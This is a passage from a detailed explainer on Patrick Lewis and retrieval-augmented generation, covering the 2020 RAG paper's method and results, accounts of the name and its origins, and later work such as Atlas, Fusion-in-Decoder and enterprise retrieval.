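# Patrick Lewis's interviews and talks on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)

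## Patrick Lewis and the 2020 paper that named RAG

Patrick Lewis is a London-based machine-learning researcher and the lead author of the 2020 paper that named retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, a language model writes its answer with the help of documents that a search has just found. Without the search, the model answers from its parametric knowledge, which is what training has stored in its weights. That knowledge usually doesn't include a company's internal files or this morning's news, so a question about either may produce a hallucination, a plausible statement that is false or has no support in the model's sources. RAG supplies the missing text when the question is asked. In *Patrick Lewis* (2024), an entry in TIME's list of the 100 most influential people in AI, the reporter Harry Booth counted Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Nvidia among the companies that had adopted RAG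 over the previous year.

### From chemistry to Cohere

Lewis first played with language models as a chemistry student, hoping that computers could help people understand and use knowledge, and told TIME of being "still kind of chasing that nearly 10 years later". Lewis went on to a doctorate in natural language processing. According to the biography in a University of Edinburgh seminar notice, *Friday, 24th February 2023* (2023), Lewis split the doctorate between University College London and Facebook AI Research (FAIR), working with Sebastian Riedel and Pontus Stenetorp, and then became a research scientist at FAIR, by then part of Meta AI. RAG dates from the doctoral years. When Facebook AI's *Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2020) presented the system to a wider readership that September, Lewis signed as "FAIR PhD Student", beside Riedel, Douwe Kiela and Aleksandra Piktus. Underline's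 *Patrick Lewis*, an undated profile from shortly after the doctorate, comes close to describing RAG's purpose when it mentions Lewis's interest in models that "precisely access, apply and attribute knowledge".

In 2022 Lewis joined Cohere, a start-up that sells language models to businesses. The Edinburgh notice of February 2023 lists Lewis as a research scientist at Cohere. By November 2023 Lewis was leading a RAG team there, according to Merritt (2023) in *What Is Retrieval-Augmented Generation, aka RAG?* on NVIDIA's blog. On 5 September 2024 TIME gave Lewis's title as director of machine learning, which is the last confirmed post. The page *Patrick S. H. Lewis* in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, lists a 2025 conference paper, but it still gives Lewis's affiliations as University College London and Facebook, so it does not show where Lewis works now.

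### How the 2020 system worked

By 2020 researchers had shown that large language models store a good deal of factual knowledge in their weights. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) wrote that this knowledge was hard to revise or extend, that it was hard to tell which part of it a model had used for an answer, and that such models hallucinate. Two recent systems, REALM and ORQA, had already combined a language model with a trainable search, but researchers had tested them only on questions whose answers could be copied from a passage. RAG combined the search with a model that generates free-form text.

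Before the system answered any questions, Lewis and colleagues split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages and ran each one through an encoder built on Google's BERT model. The encoder turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The stored embeddings made up the index.

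Facebook AI used the question "When did the first mammal appear on Earth?" to explain what came next. A second encoder turns the question into an embedding of its own. The retriever, the part of the system that searches a collection and returns the passages most likely to help, then looks for the passages whose embeddings best match it. Here these might come from the articles "Mammal", "History of Earth" and "Evolution of Mammals". Matching means taking the inner product of two embeddings (multiply them number by number and add up), and the scores become probabilities:

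$$p(z|x) \propto \exp\left(d(z)^{\top} q(x)\right)$$

where x is the question, z a passage, and q(x) and d(z) their embeddings. Search of this kind, by closeness of embeddings, is dense retrieval. Sparse retrieval, the older kind, goes by shared words.

The passages then go to the generator, the language model that writes the answer from the question and the retrieved passages. Lewis and colleagues used BART-large, a model with 400 million parameters. It reads the question joined to one passage at a time, so five passages lead to five separate sets of predictions for the answer, and the system has to merge them. The paper has two recipes for this. RAG-Sequence assumes that a single document supports the whole answer:

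$$p_{\text{Sequence}}(y|x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z|x) \prod_{i} p(y_i|x,z,y_{1:i-1})$$

RAG-Token allows each token (a word or a piece of one) to draw on a different document:

$$p_{\text{Token}}(y|x) \approx \prod_{i} \sum_{z} p(z|x)\, p(y_i|x,z,y_{1:i-1})$$

In both formulas, y is the answer, y_i is its i-th token, and the sum runs over the few documents the retriever returned. The formulas differ only in the order of the sum and the product.

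A small case shows how much the order matters. Suppose the retriever returns two documents, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the answer has two words. Reading the first document, the generator gives those words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Reading the second, it gives them 0.1 and 0.9. RAG-Sequence multiplies along each document and then adds:

$$0.7 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.063 + 0.027 = 0.09$$

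RAG-Token averages over the documents at each word and then multiplies:

$$(0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1) \times (0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9) = 0.66 \times 0.34 = 0.2244$$

Neither document supports both words, so under RAG-Sequence the answer gets a low probability from each document. RAG-Token can take the first word from the first document and the second word from the second. That combination contributes 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.1701, about three quarters of RAG-Token's total, and RAG-Sequence has no term for it. RAG-Sequence does better when one document supports both words. If the first document gave both words 0.9 and the second gave both 0.1, the answer's probability would be 0.57 under RAG-Sequence and 0.4356 under RAG-Token.

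Lewis and colleagues found an example of this mixing when they had RAG-Token write a quiz clue about Hemingway from five retrieved documents. One document mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* and another *A Farewell to Arms*. As RAG-Token began each title, it gave more weight to the document that mentioned it, but the weights evened out after the title's first word. BART on its own could finish both titles from a partial prompt, so the model needed the documents only to start each title and could complete it from parametric knowledge.

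RAG-Sequence is also more complicated to run. RAG-Token gives one probability for each possible next token, so an ordinary search can look for the most likely answer. RAG-Sequence requires a separate search for candidate answers with each retrieved document, then scores each candidate with the documents that did not produce it. Lewis and his colleagues offered a shortcut that skips this second step and treats the missing scores as zero.

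### Training the two parts together

The researchers trained the system to raise the probability of the correct answer to each question, without labels showing which passage it should have found. The retriever can learn from this because its probabilities are part of the formula for the answer's probability. For RAG-Sequence, the training signal for a passage's score equals its probability once the correct answer is known, minus its probability from the question alone. In the example above, both documents support the answer equally badly, so neither score would move. In the reversed case, knowing the answer would raise the first document's probability from 0.7 to about 0.995, so training would shift the question's embedding towards that document.

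Lewis and colleagues trained only the generator and the question encoder together. They left the document encoder unchanged because updating it would have meant rebuilding the index periodically. The retriever came already trained from Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), an earlier system whose developers had used labelled passages for two of the question sets later used to test RAG.

Joint training raised RAG-Sequence's score on the development portion of Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, from 41.2% with a frozen retriever to 44.0%. With BM25, a standard word-matching method, it scored 31.8%, so most of dense retrieval's advantage was present before joint training began. On FEVER, a fact-checking task, BM25 did slightly better than dense retrieval (75.1% against 74.5% in the version with three possible verdicts). The researchers suggested that this may have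 been because FEVER's claims centre on named entities, which word matching finds easily.

### What the paper reported

The main test was open-domain question answering, in which a system gets a question without any accompanying text. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched a reference answer. The comparison systems were T5-11B, a Google model with 11 billion parameters that answered without retrieving any text; a version of T5 with extra training on names and dates; and REALM and DPR, which retrieved passages and extracted the answer. The table below gives the 2020 scores as percentages, with two columns for TriviaQA because the T5 results used a different test set.

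| System | Natural Questions | TriviaQA, standard test | TriviaQA, Wikipedia test | WebQuestions | CuratedTrec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B | 34.5 | – | 50.1 | 37.4 | – |
| T5-11B, extra training | 36.6 | – | 60.5 | 44.7 | – |
| REALM | 40.4 | – | – | 40.7 | 46.8 |
| DPR | 41.5 | 57.9 | – | 41.1 | 50.6 |
| RAG-Token | 44.1 | 55.2 | 66.1 | 45.5 | 50.0 |
| RAG-Sequence | 44.5 | 56.8 | 68.0 | 45.2 | 52.2 |

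RAG scored highest on three of the four question sets. On the fourth, TriviaQA, it beat T5 but trailed DPR on the standard test. Its lead over DPR on Natural Questions was a useful but modest three points. The comparison with T5 is more striking because RAG's generator had less than a twenty-seventh as many parameters and relied on knowledge stored in the index. On Natural Questions, RAG still answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer, while a system that can only copy from passages would score zero in those cases.

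Lewis and colleagues tested free writing with the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where contestants hear a factual clue and must name the thing it describes. They gave the system the name and had it write the clue. Human evaluators compared 452 pairs of clues, one from RAG-Token and one from BART without retrieval. They judged RAG's clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and BART's in 7.1%. They found both poor in 17.7% and reached no majority in 20.8%. The paper reports that both clues were good in 17% of pairs in the text but 11.7% in the table. The lower figure is probably right, because the table's column adds up to 100. The ratings are good evidence that retrieval helped this generator, but they don't measure how often it hallucinates. The paper's broader remark that RAG models "hallucinate less" rests on the researchers' own reading of the outputs.

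The index swap bears more directly on the case for keeping knowledge outside the model. The researchers listed 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" using a Wikipedia index from each date, without retraining the model in between. The system correctly named 70% of the 2016 office-holders with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 office-holders with the 2018 index. When the index and year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% (2018 index, 2016 leaders) and 4% (2016 index, 2018 leaders). The answers therefore followed the documents rather than the model's weights. An answer is faithful if it agrees with the retrieved documents, whether or not the documents are right. A system that named the 2016 president in 2018 because its index was old would be faithful but wrong. The test was easy, since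 it used short questions from a single template, yet even with the right index the system missed about three answers in ten.

On 28 September 2020 the team released RAG through Hugging Face's Transformers library, a widely used collection of open-source models, and Facebook AI promised that developers could use it with "just five lines of code". The name has since spread beyond the original method. Lewis and colleagues called RAG a "general-purpose fine-tuning recipe", meaning that one architecture could be trained for many tasks. Merritt explained the same phrase as a way to connect nearly any language model to practically any outside source, which is how most people now understand RAG. A developer who follows Cohere's current tutorial trains neither part of the system. The application passes the question and documents to a ready-made model, which returns an answer with citations. The 2020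 system searched once, using the question as it stood, whereas in agentic RAG the model determines when and what to search, often several times for one task.

### Public appearances

The records of Lewis's later remarks about RAG, including an apology for the name, vary widely. Merritt and TIME printed quotations. Three podcast interviews exist as recordings: Machine Learning Street Talk's *#100 Dr. PATRICK LEWIS (co:here)* (2023), Weaviate Podcast's *Patrick Lewis on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2023) and Machine Learning Street Talk's *Patrick Lewis (Cohere)*. The last has a published chapter list, which gives the topics but not what Lewis said about them. There is an abstract for the Edinburgh seminar, and KDD Cup 2024's *Keynotes* has one for a talk at the data-mining competition's workshop. The workshop programme, KDD Cup 2024's *Workshop* (2024), links to slides for most speakers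 but not for Lewis. For a conference in Singapore, there is only a passing mention by Merritt.

| Date | Venue | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2023 | Machine Learning Street Talk, episode 100 | Recording |
| 24 February 2023 | University of Edinburgh, seminar | Abstract |
| 14 November 2023 | Weaviate Podcast, episode 76 | Recording |
| By 15 November 2023 | Conference of database developers, Singapore | Mention |
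| 15 November 2023 | NVIDIA's blog, interview with Merritt | Quotation |
| 27 August 2024 | KDD Cup 2024, workshop in Barcelona | Abstract |
| 5 September 2024 | TIME, profile | Quotation |
| 16 September 2024 (filming: June 2024) | Machine Learning Street Talk, second interview | Recording |

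## The NVIDIA interview: the apology for the name and the origin story

Lewis commented on the name in an interview that Merritt published on NVIDIA's blog on 15 November 2023. Lewis was in Singapore for a conference at the time. Merritt wrote that Lewis "apologized for the unflattering acronym", but that wording is Merritt's, and neither of the article's two quotations from Lewis about the name contains an apology. Lewis said "We definitely would have put more thought into the name" if he and his co-authors had known how widely their work would spread. He also recalled that they had always planned to find a nicer-sounding name, but when they came to write the paper, "no one had a better idea".

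Lewis may have apologised in a part of the conversation that Merritt only summarised, but the quotations express only a small regret about how the name sounds. Lewis does not call the name inaccurate or wish the method had been different, and the same article reports Lewis's belief that RAG is the future of generative AI.

NVIDIA has updated the article since 2023, but Lewis's remarks have not changed. They are identical in an earlier version of Merritt's text reprinted by World Wide Technology, an NVIDIA partner. Most of the changes are in the passages about NVIDIA's products. NVIDIA recommended its NeMo framework and Triton server in the earlier version, and now recommends a "Blueprint for RAG" and NeMo Retriever. The closing paragraph now promotes "agentic AI", a phrase the earlier version doesn't contain, so it isn't evidence of what anyone predicted in 2023.

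NVIDIA had commercial reasons to publish the piece, since it sells chips and software for running RAG. Both versions advertise a 150-fold speed-up on its GH200 chip over an ordinary processor. The company's glossary page, NVIDIA's *What Is Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)?*, illustrates the technique with a diagram of its own products. According to NVIDIA's *From RAG to Richness*, the company's investment arm also took part in an $80 million funding round for Contextual AI, a start-up that Lewis's co-author Douwe Kiela co-founded. These interests are a reason for caution about the article's claims that RAG is cheap and easy to set up, but they seem unlikely to have affected Lewis's complaint about the acronym.

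Kiela remembers the name in much the same way. In *RAG Inventor Talks Agents, Grounded AI, and Enterprise Impact*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Madrona, he says the authors always joke that "we should have come up with a much better name", and that it somehow stuck. The quote comes from a machine-made transcript edited for clarity. Lewis's quoted words fit a running joke among co-authors better than a formal apology.

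In February 2024 the legal-technology blogger Doug Austin nevertheless repeated the apology in Merritt's wording, in eDiscovery Today's *Want to Wipe Out GenAI Hallucinations?*. Austin linked to the NVIDIA article but put no quotation marks around the copied sentence, so a reader would take the apology as plain fact. Austin also left out Lewis's explanation that nobody had a better idea. Austin replied to Lewis affectionately, "Nonsense! I love it just as it is!" Austin liked the pun on wiping something out with a rag, although the post concedes that RAG may only reduce hallucinations. One blog post and one reprint are little evidence of how people received the remark, but they show how a reporter's summary can become the standard account.

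### What the name came to cover

In 2020 Lewis and colleagues used the name RAG for a method of training a retriever and a generator together. By 2023 most people were using it for something simpler. Kiela complained about this a month before the NVIDIA interview, in a conversation published by Snorkel AI as *Retrieval augmented generation (RAG)*, saying that what people now called RAG was "almost a baseline in the original RAG paper". Kiela thought reviewers would have rejected a paper that only connected a language model to a vector database, a searchable store of embeddings. In a Stanford lecture, according to a machine transcript, Kiela called the version without training "frozen RAG" and found it inelegant.

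The 2020 paper distinguishes less sharply between frozen and trained systems than Kiela does. Kiela told Madrona that the paper's frozen baseline involved no training and "doesn't really work", then softened this to say that training does a lot better. But Lewis and colleagues froze only the retriever in that experiment and still trained the generator. They did not test the wholly untrained system that many companies now build. On the four question-answering sets, freezing the retriever lowered RAG-Sequence's scores by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points and RAG-Token's by 0.8 to 9.4, but the frozen systems still worked.

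The paper's labels are also looser than its definition. It calls one of these variants "RAG-Sequence-Frozen" and another "RAG-Sequence-BM25", after the word-matching method that took the place of the trained retriever. The authors were therefore already using the name for systems in which only the generator learned. Kiela also had a product to distinguish from frozen RAG, because Contextual AI sold jointly trained systems under the name "RAG 2.0". (Kiela has since left the company's top post, and AI Engineer's *Douwe Kiela* describes the former chief executive as a researcher at Google DeepMind.)

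Kiela's explanation of the change is more convincing than the complaint about it. In-context learning is a model's ability to work out what to do from the text in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Kiela told Madrona that the concept barely existed when the team built RAG and became important with OpenAI's GPT-3. Developers could then paste retrieved passages into a prompt and get a usable answer. After ChatGPT, the strongest models were available only through their makers' interfaces. Customers could change the prompt but could not retrain the model together with a retriever, so most companies could use only the version of RAG without joint training.

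Official and everyday definitions have followed this practice. The US standards institute NIST, in a glossary entry from a 2025 report, defines RAG as a system in which a model is "paired with a separate information retrieval system" that supplies relevant text for its answer, and does not require joint training. NIST adds that RAG allows a model's internal knowledge to be modified without retraining. This is loosely worded, because the parametric knowledge does not change. Rijo (2026) is more exact in *Explaining retrieval-augmented generation*: "The model itself is unchanged; only its input differs." The developer Simon Willison, in *35 posts tagged "rag"*, calls RAG a "trick" for adding relevant context to a prompt, and accepts ordinary text search as well as search by embeddings.

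The retrieval researcher Benjamin Clavié goes further still. In June 2025 he gave a talk titled "I don't use RAG, I just retrieve documents", which hamel.dev's *P1* (2025) summarises slide by slide. By his definition, someone who copies a document into a prompt by hand is technically doing RAG. NIST's definition would exclude that case because no retrieval system is involved.

Clavié was responding to the slogan "RAG is dead", which some people defend by arguing that coding assistants such as Claude Code manage without RAG. Clavié replied that these people use "RAG" to mean one kind of search, in which software compresses each document into a single embedding and returns the closest matches. Marketing spread that meaning in 2023 and 2024 because it was simple to sell. The method does have weaknesses, because an embedding of about a thousand numbers cannot preserve everything in a document,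 and an embedding model trained on web searches may handle a company's own code badly. But an assistant that searches files with a keyword tool is still retrieving text for a model to read. Clavié compared the slogan to announcing the death of HTML, the language of web pages, because designers now style them with CSS.

Another argument is that models can now read enough text at once that they no longer need search. According to hamel.dev, Clavié answered that even ten million tokens is small compared with many companies' archives, and that putting everything into every prompt would be slow and expensive. Models will also always lack information that appeared after their training, such as a new company policy.

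Clavié is right that the slogan holds only for a narrow sense of the word, but this is partly a matter of definition, since RAG can hardly die if any way of giving a model outside text counts as RAG. The practical claim, that models will go on needing outside information, is the stronger part of the case. The narrow sense also shares its search method with the 2020 system, which took its retriever from *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020). That retriever represents each 100-word passage as a single embedding of 768 numbers. The popular version of 2023 dropped the joint training but kept the single-embedding search, which Clavié considers out of date.

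A better name, in the sense Lewis and Kiela seem to have meant, probably wouldn't have prevented the confusion. The words "retrieval-augmented generation" accurately describe both the 2020 system and its untrained successors, because they don't specify whether the system is trained. A prettier acronym could easily have had the same gap. Keeping the original meaning would have required a more specific name, and developers who skipped the training would then have wanted another word for what they were doing.

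Google's REALM is a rough comparison. Its name sounds better than RAG, and its full title, *Retrieval-Augmented Language Model Pre-Training*, specifies the training stage, but REALM has remained the name of one system. Kiela instead told Madrona that RAG succeeded because the whole field was moving towards generative AI and the G in RAG matched. Both explanations may be true. If the first is, a name precise enough to prevent the confusion might also have stayed in the research literature.

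### How RAG began, according to Lewis and Kiela

The NVIDIA article also gives Lewis's account of RAG's origins, partly in quotation and partly in Merritt's summary. According to the summary, Lewis's team in London was looking for ways to pack more knowledge into a model's parameters and drew inspiration from a paper by Google researchers. Lewis recalled the group imagining "a trained system that had a retrieval index in the middle of it" and that could learn to write any text one wanted. This description includes training, so Lewis's idea of the original project matches the narrow meaning of RAG.

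Lewis then connected a retriever from another Meta team to the work in progress, and the first results were surprisingly good. Lewis's supervisor said, "Whoa, take the win", and added that such things didn't happen often. Merritt does not name the supervisor. Of the two researchers Lewis worked with during the doctorate, Riedel is a likelier guess than Stenetorp because Riedel co-authored the RAG paper.

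Kiela starts the story at a different point, telling Madrona that RAG grew out of doctoral research on grounding, which means connecting language to something outside it. For instance, a system might learn the word "cat" partly from pictures of cats. Kiela and Ethan Perez, then a doctoral student working with Kiela, wondered whether they could ground language in other text instead, and Wikipedia was the obvious choice. They found that Riedel and Lewis in London already had impressive models for open-domain question answering, and the two groups began working together. Kiela also considers it lucky that colleagues at Facebook had already built FAISS, a library for searching quickly through large numbers of embeddings.

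These accounts are compatible and seem to describe two sides of a merger. Kiela credits the London group with the first models, and Merritt reports that Lewis credits Perez and Kiela with major contributions. The paper by Lewis and colleagues contains both starting points. Its main test is open-domain question answering, and its statement on social impact describes RAG as "more strongly grounded in real factual knowledge", with Wikipedia as the example. It also confirms that the team used both the borrowed retriever and FAISS. Lewis is listed first of twelve authors, Perez second, Riedel second to last and Kiela last, which is consistent with a joint project. None of this shows who had the idea first, and Lewis's memory is the only source for the supervisor's remark.

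People outside the team have been less careful about credit. NVIDIA's article on Contextual AI attributes the 2020 paper to "Kiela and his team" and never mentions Lewis. It also says that Kiela and Amanpreet Singh, the start-up's other founder, first described the architecture in that paper, but Singh is not an author. The article promotes a company that NVIDIA had invested in, so it should carry little weight on this question.

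#### The borrowed retriever

The retriever from "another Meta team" was Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), which Vladimir Karpukhin and colleagues had posted in April 2020, a month before the RAG paper. Karpukhin and Wen-tau Yih co-wrote both papers, and a later version of the DPR paper also lists Lewis. The RAG paper cites DPR with an earlier author list that does not include him. The NVIDIA article's phrase is therefore fair for when Lewis tried the retriever, but by the end of the year he was a co-author of both papers.

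Karpukhin and colleagues trained DPR on questions paired with passages that answered them. Training raised the inner product between a question's embedding and that of its own passage, and lowered it for passages paired with other questions in the same batch and for one passage that BM25 had ranked highly but that did not contain the answer. The trained retriever could match "bad guy" in a question to "villain" in a passage, which a search for shared words would miss. On Natural Questions, DPR's top five passages included an answer 65.2% of the time, compared with 42.9% for BM25. DPR outperformed BM25 even when trained on only a thousand examples.

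Lewis's first attempt may also have gone so well because the RAG team started with a retriever that already worked. Lewis told Merritt that such systems can be hard to set up correctly the first time, and *REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes one reason. If the retriever starts with poor embeddings, it returns irrelevant documents, and the language model learns to ignore them. The retriever then gets no useful signal from the model's answers and cannot improve.

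#### REALM as a forerunner

Merritt does not name the Google paper that inspired the group. REALM is the most likely candidate. Rijo dates it to 10 February 2020 and the RAG paper to 22 May, and Lewis and colleagues discuss REALM in their introduction. They also discuss ORQA there, an earlier Google system, so it could also be the source. Kiela praised REALM to Madrona but described it as similar work from around the same time, which suggests a parallel project more than a source. The dates are consistent with both accounts, since a team that had begun before February could still have drawn on REALM in the spring.

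Whatever its influence on the team, REALM had much of the mathematics first. Guu and colleagues hid words in sentences and trained a model to fill them in with the help of retrieved documents. For a sentence x with a missing word y, the model's probability of the right word is a weighted average over the documents z:

$$p(y|x) = \sum_{z} p(y|z,x)\, p(z|x)$$

RAG-Sequence has the same form, with a whole answer in place of the missing word. Guu and colleagues also worked out how training changes each document's retrieval score. The push on the score is

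$$r(z) = p(z|x)\,\frac{p(y|z,x) - p(y|x)}{p(y|x)}$$

so a document's score rises if the document makes the right word more likely than it was on average. One of their examples is the phrase "the ___ at the top of the pyramid", where the missing word is "pyramidion". Suppose the retriever gives a document about pyramidions a probability of 0.2, and the model finds the right word with probability 0.8 when it reads that document. With the other documents, the probability averages 0.05. The overall probability is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2, and the push on the useful document's score is 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2)/0.2 = 0.6. This equals the document's probability once the right word is known (0.8) minus its probability beforehand (0.2). The retriever in RAG-Sequence learns by the same rule.

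Even RAG's main way of saving computation during training had a precedent. Guu and colleagues rebuilt REALM's document index every few hundred steps during pre-training, which takes a lot of computation. When they then trained REALM to answer questions, they built the index once and updated only the question encoder. Lewis and colleagues did the same throughout RAG's training.

Unlike REALM, which copies its answers from documents, RAG generates its own text. The RAG team also avoided REALM's specialised pre-training by starting from a ready-made retriever and generator.

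Kiela told Madrona that the RAG team was the first to make a vector database and a generative model work together. This seems defensible if it means combining a trained dense retriever with a general-purpose generator. It would be too broad as a claim about generating from retrieved text, because Lewis and colleagues themselves cite earlier dialogue systems that wrote replies from passages found by word matching. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) sensibly describes REALM as one of the first systems to build retrieval into pre-training, and credits RAG with popularising retrieval-augmented generation for tasks that depend on factual knowledge.

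## Podcast interviews: how to build and evaluate RAG systems

Lewis discussed RAG at greater length in three podcast interviews, which together run for more than two and a half hours. Their published notes don't quote Lewis's answers, so the technical explanations below come from the relevant papers, several of which Lewis co-wrote.

The first interview was a 26-minute conversation on Machine Learning Street Talk in February 2023. Its short notes cite the 2020 RAG paper, a later system called Atlas, and RETRO, a DeepMind system that searches trillions of tokens. A 59-minute episode of the Weaviate Podcast followed in November 2023. The longest of its thirteen chapters is on training the retriever and generator together. Lewis then returned to Machine Learning Street Talk for a 74-minute interview, filmed in Seattle in June 2024.

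Two of the hosts had commercial ties to the subject. Datacast describes Weaviate as a business built around an open-source vector database, a type of product many developers use for RAG. The 2024 interview was part of a partnership with Cohere, then Lewis's employer. In the notes to the partnership's first episode, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst on building LLM apps for business* (2024), the hosts described its purpose as "to release content for them" and planned two shows a month. In the notes to both episodes, they do not mention payment and state that they "were not told what to say". The notes to Lewis's episode also recommend Cohere's models as "amazing for RAG". This is a reason to be wary of any comparison between Cohere's models and their rivals, but much less of a reason to distrust an explanation of how retrieval works.

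### Atlas: facts in an index instead of parameters

*Atlas* appears in the notes to both 2023 interviews. In that paper, Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) asked whether a model that has seen only a few examples of a task needs to store many facts in its weights, or whether an index can hold them instead.

Their retriever, Contriever, had learned to embed text without any labelled pairs of questions and passages. Their generator was T5, the Google model that the RAG paper had used as its comparison without retrieval. Before giving Atlas any questions, they trained both parts on ordinary text. They hid about 15% of a passage, in short stretches, and had the retriever use the rest to find 20 other passages. The generator then filled in the gaps. The index held nearly 400 million passages from Wikipedia and the wider web. The researchers removed the original passage from the search results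 so that Atlas could not copy the missing text from it.

After further training on 64 examples from Natural Questions, the largest Atlas model, with 11 billion parameters, answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters and no retrieval, scored 39.6%. The comparison is slightly uneven, because Izacard and colleagues adjusted Atlas's weights using the 64 examples, while PaLM only had examples in its prompt. Atlas scored 45.1% when its index contained only Wikipedia from December 2018, close to when people had typed the questions, and 41.3% with Wikipedia from December 2021.

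Atlas did less well on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Given five examples per subject, it scored 47.9%, ahead of GPT-3's 43.9% but far behind the 67.5% of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. An index can therefore replace a great many parameters when the task is to recall a fact, but the evidence that it can replace them for harder questions is much weaker. (The Weaviate notes are enthusiastic about what small models with retrieval could do for the economics of AI, but that enthusiasm is the host's.)

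### How Fusion-in-Decoder combines passages

Atlas processes its passages with Fusion-in-Decoder, which Gautier Izacard and Edouard Grave introduced in 2020 and which had its own chapter in the Weaviate interview. As in the original RAG, an encoder processes the question together with one passage at a time. Fusion-in-Decoder then joins the encoded passages into a single sequence, so the decoder can use all of them to generate each word. The original RAG instead made separate predictions from the passages and averaged them.

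Suppose someone asks which of two companies is older, and each founding date is in a different passage. The original RAG model averages two predictions, each made from only one of the dates, while a Fusion-in-Decoder model can use both dates when it generates the answer.

A simpler way to do this would be to join the passages before encoding them. Izacard and colleagues rejected it because the encoder compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Twenty 200-token passages joined into one 4,000-token text require 16 million comparisons. Encoding them separately requires 20 × 200², or 800,000. Developers who now paste all their passages into a chat model's prompt are accepting the extra computation that Fusion-in-Decoder avoided.

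With the full training set, Fusion-in-Decoder scored 51.4% on Natural Questions, compared with 44.5% for RAG-Sequence. The systems also differed in other ways, so the new way of combining passages may not explain the whole gain.

### Is joint training worth the trouble?

Kiela objected that nobody had trained the parts of "frozen RAG" to work together. Atlas tests that objection better than the 2020 paper does, because Izacard and colleagues varied the training of each part separately. The table shows results, in percentages, for Atlas with a three-billion-parameter generator on a filtered form of Natural Questions.

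| Training before the task | 64 examples | 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval at any stage | 6.5 | 10.7 |
| Retrieval added only for the task | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Generator trained with a fixed retriever | 39.9 | 45.3 |
| Both trained together | 45.0 | 44.9 |

Most of the improvement came from teaching the generator to use documents. Also training the retriever added five points with 64 examples and nothing with 1,024. Updating the retriever mattered more during training on the task itself. When the researchers froze it at that stage, the score fell from 45.0% to 36.8% with 64 examples and from 47.0% to 38.0% with 1,024.

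These results only partly support Kiela. T5 needed training to use retrieved text, but current chat models can already do this, so most companies no longer have to train for the largest gain in the table. Adapting the retriever to a company's own questions could still be worthwhile if the company has some questions with known answers.

Izacard and colleagues compared four ways of training the retriever. The one they chose, Perplexity Distillation, uses the generator to measure how helpful each passage is. For a question q with the correct answer a, the generator works out how probable the answer is when it reads each passage d on its own. Dividing by the total gives a target for each passage:

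$$p_k = \frac{p_{\text{LM}}(a|d_k,q)}{\sum_i p_{\text{LM}}(a|d_i,q)}$$

Training then moves the retriever's probabilities towards these targets. Suppose the retriever gives three passages probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the correct answer has a probability of 0.6 with the first passage, 0.3 with the second and 0.1 with the third. The answer probabilities already add up to 1, so they are the targets, and the second passage's probability should fall from 0.5 to 0.3.

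The 2020 rule also uses the retriever's existing probabilities. It multiplies 0.2 by 0.6, 0.5 by 0.3 and 0.3 by 0.1, then divides each product by their total to get 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The second passage would stay at 0.5, even though the first is twice as helpful. Izacard and colleagues found that the choice made little difference in practice, with no consistent winner among the four methods, and picked this one because it was stable and took little compute.

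Joint training has another cost if it includes the document encoder, because of the repeated rebuilding of the index. Izacard and colleagues estimated the extra computation as

$$\frac{N \times P_{\text{retriever}}}{4 \times B \times K \times P_{\text{generator}} \times R}$$

where N is the number of passages in the index, B the number of examples in each training step, K the number of passages retrieved for each example, R the number of steps between rebuilds, and each P a number of parameters. With 37 million passages, 64 examples, 20 retrieved passages, a rebuild every 1,000 steps and a generator 25 times the size of the retriever, the extra cost is about 29%. Training only the question encoder, as the RAG team did in 2020, avoids it entirely. With 64 examples this shortcut even did slightly better than updating everything (45.0% against 44.3%), but with 1,024 it did worse (44.9% against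 47.0%).

### Where dense and sparse retrieval fail

The 2024 interview has a five-minute chapter on the trade-offs between dense and sparse retrieval. Some results in the RAG paper had already favored dense retrieval, while others favored sparse.

Suppose an employee asks, "Can I bring my dog to the office?" and the company's policy reads, "Pets are not permitted on the premises." The question and the policy have no important word in common, so a sparse search may rank the policy below a memo about office furniture. A dense search has a good chance of finding the policy, because "dog" and "pets" have similar embeddings, as do "office" and "premises".

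*Reasoning over Public and Private Data in Retrieval-Based Systems* (Arora, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from its collection that is likely to cause the opposite failure. The question asks for the job of whoever sent an e-mail "on 3/15/01 at 3:26 PM" with Susan McCabe as the first recipient. A dense search may miss this e-mail, because a message sent to the same person a few minutes later might have almost the same embedding. A sparse search can look for the exact time and name, but a second search would still be needed, because the sender's job title is in the signature of a different e-mail.

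The obvious remedy is to run both kinds of search and merge the results, though this requires a second index. It would be especially useful in companies, where people often search for product codes, dates and surnames.

### Searching a company's files

Another listed topic of the 2024 interview is how enterprise search differs from web search. The study by Arora and colleagues gives some idea of the difference. It introduced ConcurrentQA, a set of 18,439 questions, which had its own chapter on the Weaviate Podcast. The answers are in two collections: 5.2 million passages from Wikipedia, standing in for public information, and 47,000 from e-mails that US regulators released while investigating Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

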